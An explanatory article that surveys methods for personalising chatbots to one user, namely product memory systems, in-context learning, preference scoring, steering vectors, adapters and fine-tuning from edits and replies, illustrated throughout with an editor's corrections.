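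Trial-error-explain learning reproduces each stage by changing the prompt instead of the weights. The user's texts go into the prompt as examples to imitate, a technique known as in-context learning. The model then attempts a text that the user has already written and explains how its attempt differs from the original. The attempt, labelled as a failure, and the explanation are then added to the prompt.

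Suppose the editor supplies five old contract summaries. The assistant summarises one of those contracts itself and finds that it opened with a heading and a sentence about the document's purpose, whereas the editor went straight to the parties and the sum involved. Corrections might never have revealed that habit, because the editor may not be aware of it. The explanation identifies which of the many differences between the two texts the model should attend to next time.

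Gao and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for adding explanations. Showing the model only past drafts and edits did not help with emails. When the model stated the preference behind those edits before writing, editing fell by 22% compared with no learning. On summaries, this extra step did not improve on the examples alone.

A collection of old texts also has gaps. Five contract summaries show nothing about what the editor wants from a medical answer, however long the assistant practises on them. The method works better on the first day, when the assistant has samples but no corrections, than in the weeks that follow.

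### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

Commercial chatbots also keep notes about their users, but take them mainly from conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. The first, in April 2024, was a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to it only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It might not save a passing complaint about bullet points, and the notes it did save tended to go out of date.

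In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which compiles memories from past chats without waiting for an instruction. At first this supplemented the saved list. The version OpenAI released in June 2026 is a standalone memory system that updates its memories over time, so a planned trip becomes a past one once the date has gone by. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile under headings such as work and travel, which replaces the earlier list of separate facts.

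OpenAI evaluates the memory against three goals:

- **Carrying context forward.** ChatGPT should use facts from earlier chats. Asked about accessories for "my photography setup", it should recommend ones that fit the camera the user has already described.
- **Following preferences.** A vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. This goal also covers instructions about the answers themselves, which is where the editor's length limit belongs.
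- **Staying current.** A user who has returned from Singapore should not get restaurants in Singapore.

The Decoder reports OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT, which rose on the first goal from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new version. On the third goal, they rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% with the new version. For preferences, *ChatGPT Memory Gets a Major Upgrade* (Rocky, 2026) gives 31.4% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2026. OpenAI designed these tests itself, but the improvement is plausible because the 2024 version could use only what it had written down at the time.

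Even by the newest score on preferences, ChatGPT failed to apply something it should have known in more than a quarter of cases. The tests also check whether a later answer uses what the user said before, which is different from what Gao and colleagues' edit distance measures. If the editor's corrections never became usable notes, an assistant could do well on all three tests and still produce drafts that take the editor as long to fix in December as they did in June.

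Automatic notes give the user less to do and less control. ChatGPT has a summary page where the user can correct an entry or tell it not to mention a subject again. But OpenAI admits that users can't see everything the memory contains, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*, a paying subscriber's post on OpenAI's forum, objects that the old list worked like a notebook, with every entry visible and reliably used, and that the system now decides what matters and gets it wrong. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but the editor would face it too if an unwanted habit came from a note that the summary page left out. The editor could complain about the habit but couldn't delete the note causing it.

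### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic has moved towards notes that users can inspect one by one. Its chatbot, Claude, gained memory for all users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. An earlier version summarised past chats once every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* introduced the current version, which saves notes during the conversation as short files, one per topic. Users can open, change or delete each file, and changes apply to every later conversation. They can also tell Claude in a chat to remember, change or forget something.

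According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each project, a workspace for related chats, has its own memory, and Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects, including the user's health, unless the user switches this on. The editor could keep all medical work in one project and ask for full detail there and short answers elsewhere, without needing an exception in either note. "Give full detail on medical questions" describes how to write, so Claude should be able to save it by default, though it wouldn't save a note that the editor takes one of the medicines unless the editor had switched that setting on.

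Users can give Google's Gemini notes in its settings or by asking in the chat, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. Gemini can also draw on past chats, and 9to5Google (2026) reported that this feature began to reach free users outside Europe in February 2026. With Google's *Make the switch*, users can bring notes from a competing chatbot by having it summarise their preferences and pasting the summary into Gemini.

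The Personal Intelligence feature also searches Gmail, Google Photos and other Google services that the user has agreed to connect. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) explains that a person's emails and photos often exceed a million-token context many times over. Gemini therefore searches for items relevant to the request and condenses them before it answers, much as CIPHER retrieves only a few notes. Venkatachary also concedes that Gemini sometimes misses corrections. A user might say "I don't usually eat steak" and get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. This happens more often with vaguer prompts, and the word "usually" leaves some doubt about what Gemini should do.

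These products can only use the corrections they receive. If the editor copies a summary into a word processor and fixes it there, the chatbot doesn't receive the edits that CIPHER would have learned from, unless it has access to that document. The editor can supply them by pasting the final version back and asking the assistant to note what changed.

### Four rounds with the editor

The editor's first week shows how a single readable note might develop. As before, the assistant begins by applying Monday's correction to everything.

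| Day | What happened | The note afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The assistant summarises a contract in 400 words of bullets. The editor replies, "Under 150 words, please, and no bullets." | All answers: under 150 words, in prose without bullets. |
| Tuesday | The next summary has 130 words of prose. The editor changes "favor" to "favour" and adds the date of a meeting. | All answers: under 150 words, in prose without bullets, British spelling. |
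| Wednesday | The assistant explains in 120 words how two medicines interact. The editor objects that medical questions need full detail. | All answers: prose without bullets, British spelling. Length: under 150 words, except medical questions, which need full detail. |
| Thursday | The assistant spends 380 words on a drug company's supply contract. The editor replies, "This is a contract. Keep it short." | All answers: prose without bullets, British spelling. Length: under 150 words, except questions about health or treatment, which need full detail. A business document about medicine is not an exception. |

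Tuesday's spelling change goes into the note, but the date of the meeting stays in the document it belongs to.

Wednesday's correction concerns only length, so the exception should change only length. The assistant splits the note into two parts and keeps the layout and spelling rules for medical answers. If it had just added "give full detail on medical questions" at the end, the note would have contained two conflicting instructions, with no indication of which took priority. Thursday's correction then narrows the exception, because "medical" covered more than the editor meant.

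For the same week, CIPHER would instead hold four separate entries, and each new one would describe only what that day's edits showed. (This assumes that the editor makes the corrections as edits, or that CIPHER is changed to accept comments too.) Suppose the editor asks about another medicine on Friday. With k = 1, CIPHER would probably retrieve Wednesday's entry, which records the preference for detail but nothing about bullets or spelling, since the editor had no reason to correct either that day. With k = 5, it would retrieve all four entries and merge them. But CIPHER stores past requests only as vectors, and the merging step uses only the notes. Unless the notes themselves mention medicine or contracts, the model would receive "under 150 words" and "full detail" with no indication of when each applies.

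A sensible arrangement would combine the two designs. The assistant would keep rules that hold everywhere, such as British spelling, in a short note that it always reads. It would store rules that depend on the situation separately, each with its condition, and retrieve them when a similar request arrives. For Friday's question, it would retrieve "full detail on questions about health or treatment", apply it alongside the standing rules, and give the editor a long answer in British English without bullets.

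## Scoring and steering answers for one user without changing the weights

Written notes suit preferences someone can put into words. A system can store numbers instead for preferences the editor can recognise but not easily describe, such as the right warmth in a letter to a client. It can use the numbers to score finished answers and pick one, to decide how to handle a request, or to shift the model's internal activations while the model writes. The chatbot's weights stay fixed in each case.

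### A score built from shared features

A preference model that learns from one person alone needs a lot of feedback. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that such a model needed over 500 comparisons from the user to perform fully. Their own method, PReF, needs 10 to 20. It assumes that people care about the same few qualities and differ mainly in how much weight they give to each, so it writes user u's score as a weighted sum:

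r_u(x, y) = Σ λᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Each feature φᵢ measures one quality of answer y to request x, in the same way for everybody. Only the weights λᵢ belong to the user. (These are a handful of numbers in the preference model, separate from the chatbot's weights.)

Suppose the features are brevity, technical depth and warmth, and the editor's λ is (1.2, −0.4, 0.3). Two answers then score as follows:

| Answer | Brevity | Technical depth | Warmth | Score for the editor |
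|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.08 − 0.08 + 0.03 = 1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 − 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.22 |

A leads by 0.81, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the editor prefers it with probability of about 0.69.

If the editor picks B instead, the weights in λ can be updated with one step of gradient ascent, the usual way to make an observed choice more probable. The step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between B and A on that feature. With a step size of 1, λ becomes about (0.78, 0.02, 0.65), and the probability of A falls to 0.53. All three weights change because the choice doesn't show which quality mattered. Later choices between answers that differ in other ways can show this. PReF refits λ to all the user's choices after each one. It selects the pairs with the highest uncertainty, which makes 15 choices as informative as more than 40 between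 random pairs.

Shenfeld and colleagues learn the features from other people's judgements. They train a neural network on data in which many users have judged the same pairs of answers, and training finds the features and each user's weights together. This training is unstable, partly because the solution isn't unique. Doubling every feature and halving every weight, for example, leaves all the predictions unchanged. They therefore start from a standard factorisation of the table of users and choices, and penalise large weights. The resulting features have no names. When GPT-4 compared answers at opposite ends of the main dimensions, it suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to the traits the researchers had used to create the data.

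A weighted sum handles exceptions badly. If A and B are answers about how two medicines interact, the editor's weights still favour the short one. Since φ depends on the request as well as the answer, a fourth feature could measure detail on medical questions. With a weight of 2 and values of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, it would bring B's score to 1.82 and A's to 1.43. But PReF can learn that feature only if the pattern shows up among the people in its training data. No feature would represent an exception peculiar to the editor, though a five-word note could cover it.

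### Picking the best of several answers

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-N sampling. The chatbot writes N answers to the same request, the preference model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This takes N times as much computation to write the answers, and it cannot supply a quality that all of them lack. It can also favour an answer that takes one preferred quality too far. For example, a six-word summary that omits the sum of money in the contract might have features (1, 0, 0) and score 1.20, higher than answer A. The system therefore needs a feature for completeness, or has to discard inadequate answers before ranking the rest.

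Shenfeld and colleagues tried this on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science or engineering. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts and chose between two answers to each. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. For the other 15, the choice was between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised one. The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they had it rewrite the default answer in many styles and took the version with the highest score. The personalised answers had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

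That is a good result for 15 clicks, especially as the features came entirely from 84 simulated users with simple tastes, such as preferring concise and formal answers. But while some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, others were close to indifferent. Volunteers also never saw answers picked with someone else's weights, so the test can't separate the benefit of fitting answers to the person from any general benefit of rewriting.

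A second test compared PReF with written instructions, using a language model to judge answers on behalf of participants in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot preferences from around the world. Answers guided by system prompts the participants had written for themselves beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. However, PReF had learned its features from the choices of people simulated in the same way, and the written prompts did not have the benefit of that data.

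### Learning from a short questionnaire

Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, use the same weighted sum but give the features names from the start. Every user fills in the same questionnaire, which has fewer than 100 questions and several ready-made answers to each. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire, without seeing anybody's choices, and proposes 20 features such as humour, brevity and visual imagery. A smaller model then rates every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. It averages over its own uncertainty, so an answer with a 40% chance of a 3 and a 60% chance of a 4 gets 3.6. Finally, FaST fits the user's 20 weights to the user's choices, with an extension of Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

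P(user picks answer k) = e^(r(k)) / Σⱼ e^(r(j))

One test used eight simulated users and open questions such as "What is civil engineering?", each with four possible answers. After learning from 50 choices, the weights predicted 75.3% of a user's choices on new questions, compared with 25% for guessing and 72.0% for a conventional reward model fully fine-tuned on the same data. Accuracy remained high with as few as 16 choices. Fitting the weights for all eight users took about 7 seconds on one ordinary processor, while fine-tuning the conventional model took about 50 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

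Better predictions did not always lead to better answers. In its full form, FaST uses the score to fine-tune a separate chatbot for each user. The variant that keeps the chatbot's weights fixed and picks the best of N answers raised an AI judge's rating on a five-point scale by 0.22, averaged over these users and a set of fantasy-game characters, compared with 0.51 for the best fine-tuned variant. Prompting alone did better than best-of-N. When the chatbot read all the user's past choices and wrote a description of the user before answering, its rating rose by 0.33, although prompts of this kind had predicted no more than 37.5% of choices on the open questions.

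The likely reason is that a chatbot that knows nothing about the user tends to write N similar answers, and the score can only choose among those. Thonet and colleagues name a lack of variety in the candidates as a weakness of their approach. PReF's volunteers chose from deliberately varied rewrites, which may be why best-of-N worked better there. For the editor, a system should request summaries in several lengths, layouts and tones before it applies the score. Named features would also let the editor look through the 20 weights and switch off any that seemed wrong or intrusive.

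### Inferring a hidden user vector

PReF and FaST solve a small fitting problem for each new user. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaces that step with a network called an encoder. The encoder reads a few of the user's choices and outputs a vector z, a list of numbers without assigned meanings. A preference model then computes r(x, y, z). More exactly, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over z, which also expresses how unsure it is about the user. Training on many users' choices maximises

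average log P(the user's choices | z) − β × D(encoder's distribution, standard normal distribution)

The first term favours vectors that help predict what the user picks. The second term discourages the encoder from memorising each person, and β sets its strength. In this term, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

Poddar and colleagues simulated users who always chose either the more helpful or the more honest of two answers. They gave the encoder a small set of choices, which they compare to a survey of two to eight questions. On pairs where the two kinds of user disagreed, VPL built on Llama 2 7B predicted 76.4% of choices, while a single score shared by all users predicted 47.2%. In a separate test, VPL still predicted choices better than the shared score when the researchers reversed a quarter of the survey answers. For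 language, they measured only how well the model predicted choices, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot using these scores would write better answers.

The vector can also be useless. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL on data with four kinds of user and found that the encoder gave practically the same output for everyone, whatever the strength of the penalty. Its predictions were right 57.1% of the time, no better than the shared score's 57.4%. The preference model can already predict many choices from the text of the two answers, and treating all users alike reduces the encoder's penalty to zero, so training can produce an encoder that ignores the user. To counter this, Kim and Kim invent an opposite for each user, who makes every choice the other way round, and train the encoder to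 give that opposite a mirror-image vector. This raised accuracy to 62.2%, which is still modest.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared VPL with PReF on simulated users. After five choices, the two had similar win rates over unpersonalised answers (78% and 77%). VPL reached 80% at ten choices and stayed there at twenty, while PReF climbed to 85%. PReF's explicit weights therefore look better for an assistant that collects feedback over months. Jaques, one of VPL's developers, has since switched to giving the preference model short, readable summaries of a user's history, because compressing a lot of text into one vector can reduce performance.

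### Learning when to remember, ask or answer

An assistant also has to decide whether to look up earlier conversations, check a fact or ask a question before it answers. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents FABLE, a small program outside the chatbot that learns how to make these decisions for each user. For every request, FABLE picks a memory setting, a way of getting information and a response style, which gave 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible combinations in the main experiment. It adds its choice to the prompt as an instruction, then receives a single score from −1 to 1 for how the interaction went. It gets no score for the 17 combinations it didn't pick. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because a gambler sees the payout only of the machine they played.

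FABLE gets more out of each number by splitting the combinations into parts. It models the expected feedback as

default score − cost + Σ θᵢ φᵢ(situation, action)

The default score and the cost are fixed in advance, and θ represents how this user departs from them. The features cover each part of the action, each pair of parts, and each part together with the situation. If a clarifying question annoys the editor, every combination that includes one scores lower.

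A simplified example of the update has one weight, for asking questions. The weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise in the feedback has a variance of 0.25. The predicted reaction, which is the default score minus the penalty, was 0.2, but the editor's actual reaction was −0.4, a difference of −0.6. The precision, which is one divided by the variance, rises from 1 to 1 + 1/0.25 = 5. The new mean is (−0.6/0.25)/5 = −0.48, and the variance falls to 0.2.

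To choose its next action, FABLE draws a random θ from its current distribution and takes the action that scores best under that draw, a method called Thompson sampling. While the user's preferences are uncertain, the draws vary widely and FABLE tries different actions. As the variance shrinks, its choices become more consistent. Preferences the user states at the start count as a limited amount of evidence, so later reactions can outweigh them. FABLE enforces permissions separately, by removing forbidden actions from the list before it chooses, so it can never learn how someone who always keeps memory switched off would have liked it to use memory.

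Jin, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on FABLE's regret, which is the total gap in expected feedback between its actions and the best permitted action in each situation it met. With high probability, after n interactions and with d features, the regret is at most of the order of

d^(3/2) × √n

apart from constants and logarithms. The average regret per interaction therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many interactions cut the guaranteed gap to about a tenth. For a new user the bound promises very little. With nine features, d^(3/2) is 27, and even if the omitted factors came to 1, the bound would exceed the largest regret possible (2 per interaction) for about the first 180 interactions.

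The proof assumes that the feedback equals the known default plus a weighted sum of the chosen features, with noise that averages zero and is rarely extreme. The features must be bounded, and so must the distance between the starting estimate of θ and its true value. The system must know the permitted actions before each choice, and there must always be at least one. The proof also assumes that θ never changes, so the guarantee doesn't cover an editor who comes to like longer answers.

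In the main experiment, FABLE handled simulated customer-service tasks for two kinds of user, one who wanted brief answers and one who wanted more explanation. Its answers scored 0.717 on a scale from 0 to 1 for matching the preferred length, compared with 0.435 for the same chatbot without FABLE. It completed 62.5% of tasks against 60.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gain in fit came from the preferences FABLE received at the start. It scored 0.553 without them and 0.693 with them but no learning from feedback, so that learning added only 0.024. On maths problems with one simulated user, a prompt that stated all the preferences scored 0.795 for fit and FABLE scored 0.711, though FABLE was also trying to avoid the penalties attached to more demanding styles. So far, the experiments support telling the system about the user more strongly than having it learn from the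 user's reactions.

### Adding a direction to the activations

A model's activations form a long list of numbers for each token, and adding a steering vector to them can, for example, make the output more formal or cheerful. Researchers have often computed these vectors by averaging the differences between labelled pairs of examples. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the pairs from a user's ordinary conversations, so nobody has to label anything or describe the preference.

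UPSHIFT records the activations for the first answer in each past session and for an answer the model gave after the user's feedback. In the version that worked best, it averages over all the tokens in each answer and uses the last answer of the session. It then takes the difference for each session s, averages over all S sessions, and adds a scaled copy of the result when the model answers a new request:

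d_s = h_s(corrected answer) − h_s(first answer)

v = (1/S) Σ d_s

new activation = old activation + αv

The averaging is meant to cancel whatever was specific to one conversation. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first tracking brevity and the second the topic. If three sessions with the editor give differences of (2, 1), (1, −2) and (3, 1), the average is (2, 0), which affects brevity but not topic. Adding a medical session in which the editor asked for more detail, with a difference of (−2, 0), lowers the average to (1, 0). The vector then pushes less strongly towards brevity on every request, including those about contracts, and still pushes towards brevity on medical requests, where the editor wants more detail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one vector can't switch between conflicting preferences depending on the task.

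The researchers tested UPSHIFT on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each simulated user had 60 four-round conversations with Qwen3-8B and another 60 with the larger Qwen3-32B, and neither model saw the profiles. For ten new topics per user, a judge model that had read the profile compared steered and unsteered answers without knowing which was which. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The best setting scored 1605 against 1364 for the unsteered smaller model, and 1592 against 1342 for the larger one. By the usual Elo formula, these gaps mean the steered answers would win about 80% of the time.

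Two controls tested whether the vector captured the user's preferences. Reversing its sign made the answers much worse, by about 240 points on the smaller model and 282 on the larger. The more revealing control swapped vectors between users. A user's own vector beat other people's by 32 to 72 points on the smaller model and 37 to 105 on the larger, depending on the settings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from a user-specific direction. But these margins are less than half of the gains over the unsteered models, which suggests that another user's vector would also have produced much of the improvement. Corrections from different people probably have something in common, such as a request for a more specific answer. The swap covered only five users, and the ratings come from different sets of comparisons, so this is a rough estimate of how much of the gain is user-specific.

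The strength α also has to be chosen carefully. PrefEval tests whether a model still follows a user's stated preference after the conversation has moved to another subject. On this benchmark, UPSHIFT raised Qwen3-8B's score for written answers from 68.8% to 76.4% with α at 0.05, but the score was slightly lower, 76.1%, with α at 0.07.

Other evidence suggests that steering suits some preferences much better than others. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for a range of writing preferences and applied them to summaries and emails, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The effect varied substantially between traits, and it could weaken when a vector extracted from style examples was applied to a real writing task. Combining several vectors weakened each trait further under every method they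 tried, and keeping the text coherent required separate tuning for each setting. The editor wants short answers, plain prose and British spelling together, so combining a separate vector for each would likely cause the same problems. UPSHIFT avoids adding vectors together by learning a single one, but it has to fit all these preferences into one direction.

### Access to the model

A user of a commercial chatbot can usually send text and receive text, and nothing more. That rules out some of these methods.

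| Method | What it stores for each user | Access to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| PReF with best-of-N | 6 to 8 weights in the experiments | Text only |
| FaST with best-of-N | 20 weights | Text only |
| Full FaST | 20 weights and a fine-tuned model | Permission to train the weights |
| VPL with best-of-N | A vector z, or the choices behind it | Text only |
| FABLE | Estimates of θ and their uncertainty | Text only |
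| UPSHIFT | A steering vector | Reading and changing activations |

The methods that work through text still need a program between the user and the chatbot that either requests and scores several answers or adds instructions to the prompt. PReF and VPL also need a separate preference model whose internals the developer controls. A company could build such a program around a closed model for its editors, but an editor could not do this from an ordinary chat window.

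The kind of access also affects what can be reused after the chatbot is upgraded. The editor's λ applies to the preference model's features, so the same λ can be used to rank a new chatbot's answers, just as features learned with a small Qwen model were used to rank GPT-4o's answers in the volunteer study. A steering vector fits only the model that produced it, so after an update UPSHIFT may have to recompute the vector by running the editor's old conversations through the new model.

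## Fine-tuning the model for one user

Fine-tuning changes the chatbot's weights, unlike preference models and steering vectors. The chatbot can then write the editor's short prose summaries without a note in its context or a program ranking its answers. A developer could train every weight for every user, but each user would then need a separate copy of the model, which takes up about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. Most work on personal fine-tuning therefore uses trained adapters instead.

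### What an adapter adds

A language model's layers repeatedly multiply lists of activations by large tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, keeps each chosen matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin ones:

W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and together they hold 65,536. For an input x, the adapted layer computes Wx + B(Ax). Multiplying x by A gives eight numbers, and each sets how much of one column of B is added to the output. The adapter's effect therefore depends on the input, unlike that of a steering vector, which pushes every answer the same way. One adapter could make answers about contracts shorter and answers about medicines longer.

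A common set-up adapts the query and value matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens the model uses and what it takes from them. A model with 32 layers has 64 of these matrices. At 65,536 adapter numbers per matrix, one user's adapter has 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 numbers, which take up 8.4 MB at 16 bits each. Adapters for a million users would take up about 8.4 TB.

The usual method is OPPU, short for "one PEFT per user", where PEFT means parameter-efficient fine-tuning. As *CARD* (2026) describes it, OPPU first trains the model on all users' data to adapt it to a task, then trains a separate small adapter on each user's history. *PLUME* (2026) points out that these histories vary greatly in size and quality, so training each adapter independently often causes overfitting, where the adapter learns accidental details of a few examples. After the editor's first week, for example, training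 would have to set the adapter's 4.2 million parameters from only four corrections.

Much of what a personal adapter learns may not be specific to that user. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) trained OPPU adapters for many users and looked for output directions that recur across them. 32 directions found in one group's adapters accounted for 54–68% of the change (measured by squared size) in other people's adapters, compared with 0.8% for random directions. Users' adapters may still move along a shared direction by different amounts or in opposite ways, much as PReF's users share features but weight them differently.

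Their own system, LINEUP, builds on this by training 32 small adapters that everybody shares. For each request it combines four of them, chosen from the user's history and the request itself, and then applies a correction controlled by eight numbers fitted to that user. On one classification task, it was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 61.9% for private adapters and 47.0% without personalisation. Leaving out the correction lowered LINEUP's accuracy only to 63.4%, so nearly all the gain came from combining shared parts. For 1,024 users, the private adapters would need 8.60 GB and LINEUP about 0.15 GB. (The eight numbers aren't the whole user state, since LINEUP also consults the user's history to choose the shared adapters.)

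*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) shares the matrices A and B across users and gives each user a short vector z, so that the model's weights W become W' = W + B diag(z) A. Each number in z strengthens or weakens one of the shared directions. A separate network infers z from the user's interactions, so a new user needs no training run.

### Three ways to train on an edit

The editor's corrected drafts are natural training data. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* analyses three ways to fine-tune a model on a draft y and its edited version y′.

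- **As text to copy.** Training makes y′ more probable as an answer to the same request. This is supervised fine-tuning.
- **As a preference.** The user changed y into y′, so y′ is presumably better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on such pairs without a separate reward model.
- **As a cost.** The edit distance between y and y′ is the draft's cost, as it was for CIPHER. A model learns to predict this cost, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to keep it low.

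DPO minimises

−log sigmoid(β log[p(y′)/p₀(y′)] − β log[p(y)/p₀(y)])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly the change counts. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β log(p/p₀) as the score. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the edited version relative to that of the draft.

Training a model to copy edits works badly when people fix only part of what is wrong. Suppose the editor wants 150 words but, in a hurry, cuts a 400-word draft to 250. The model then learns to write 250 words. The analysis defines γ as the lowest probability that the user turns a draft into the ideal answer. One round of editing is guaranteed to close only a fraction γ of the distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones. If γ is 0.2, up to 80% of that distance may remain in the edited texts,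 however many there are. Preference pairs avoid this limit because they show the direction of improvement, but they have to include the kinds of answer the model might later give. Otherwise, training may push the model toward answers the data don't cover. Learning from the amount of editing needs the least data when that amount follows a simple pattern.

The experiments tested only the copying and preference methods, because the cost method was too hard to implement as analysed. They used CIPHER's summary and email tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and a larger model as the simulated user. In one version of the training data, the user fixed everything that broke a preference, and in the other, only a random selection of those problems. At test time the user always fixed all of them. The table gives the edit distance per token of the draft, where lower is better.

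| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

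Copying barely improved summaries when the edits were partial, as the theory predicts. Training on preference pairs worked better in that case, but when the edits were full it made summaries worse than no training. Combining both methods in one objective produced by far the best summaries but barely helped with emails when the edits were partial.

The method in the last row uses a bandit, like FABLE's, to choose among the three models. For each request it picks the model with the lowest average edit cost so far, minus an allowance that favours models it has seldom tried. It didn't come first in any column, but it was never far behind the best method. Its largest shortfall in any setting averaged 0.16, compared with 0.58 for copying and 0.87 for preference pairs. The single objective had almost the same largest shortfall as the bandit, so the results favour combining the two signals but don't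 show which way of combining them is better.

Training used 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. An editor who corrected 20 drafts a day would need 500 working days to produce the 10,000 emails alone. A publisher with fifty editors who follow one house style could collect that many in two weeks, but the model would fit the house style rather than any one editor's preferences.

### Turning a reply into a training signal

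Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) needs far less data and no edited text. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) build on the fact that a model can usually improve an answer after reading the user's complaint. They use this ability to identify the faulty parts of the original answer, then train the model to avoid them without needing the complaint.

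1. The model receives a request x and writes an answer y. The system records the probability the model gave to each token.
2. The user replies with a message f, such as "Under 150 words, please, and no bullets."
3. The system gives the same model the request again, with f added and labelled as a future user message to be used as guidance.
4. The model doesn't write a new answer. It computes how probable each token of the old answer would have been if it had known about f.
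5. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the training signal for that token.
6. The system changes the weights so that tokens with a positive signal become more likely in response to x alone, and tokens with a negative signal less likely.

For token i, the signal is

Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, f, earlier tokens) − log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Some invented numbers show what this does to Monday's contract summary:

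| Token in the old answer | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bullet mark | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| The client's name | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The token that ends the answer | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.6 |

Training would make bullets much less likely and stopping somewhat more likely, without changing the likelihood of the client's name. A thumbs-down, by contrast, would have penalised the whole answer. When a user asked for a more formal email, the signal was strongly negative on words such as "Hey" and "Just". The signal stayed close to zero throughout when the next message was an unrelated arithmetic question, so the system doesn't need a separate step to decide which messages are feedback.

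Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the expected signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalisation term. Because that term can vary between answers, the result offers a way to interpret SDPO but doesn't guarantee that training maximises the user's satisfaction. SDPO also depends on the model understanding the user's complaint, because the update will train the model on any misreading.

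### What SDPO learned from simulated users

In the first personalisation test, Qwen3-4B summarised online posts for a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. Qwen3-8B simulated the user and judged the results on new prompts. The trained model beat the starting model in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. Each training step used 16 interactions, so the weights had changed about 3 times after 50 interactions and about 12 times after 200.

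In another run, the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its style, so the first preference had not become fixed in the weights. This is an easier test than the editor's medical exception because the new preference replaced the old one everywhere.

A longer test put Qwen3-8B through 1,500 interactions on a broad set of real prompts, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as user and judge. A new preference was introduced every 500 interactions. The profiles included dislikes of emojis, of filler such as "Good question", and of heavy formatting. The researchers compared the model with the version from just before each preference was introduced. It learned all three preferences and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. The preferences were compatible by design, so the model never had to give one up to satisfy another.

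For Qwen3-4B, the researchers also tested an "oracle", the same model without SDPO training but with the full description of the user in its prompt. SDPO, which used only the user's replies, matched the oracle and sometimes did better. That is impressive, but it doesn't settle whether preferences are better stored in notes or in weights, because the oracle was a small model with a one-line profile. The simulated user also commented on every answer, and only on its style. Real users' replies are usually new requests, so the editor would probably need many more than 50 exchanges.

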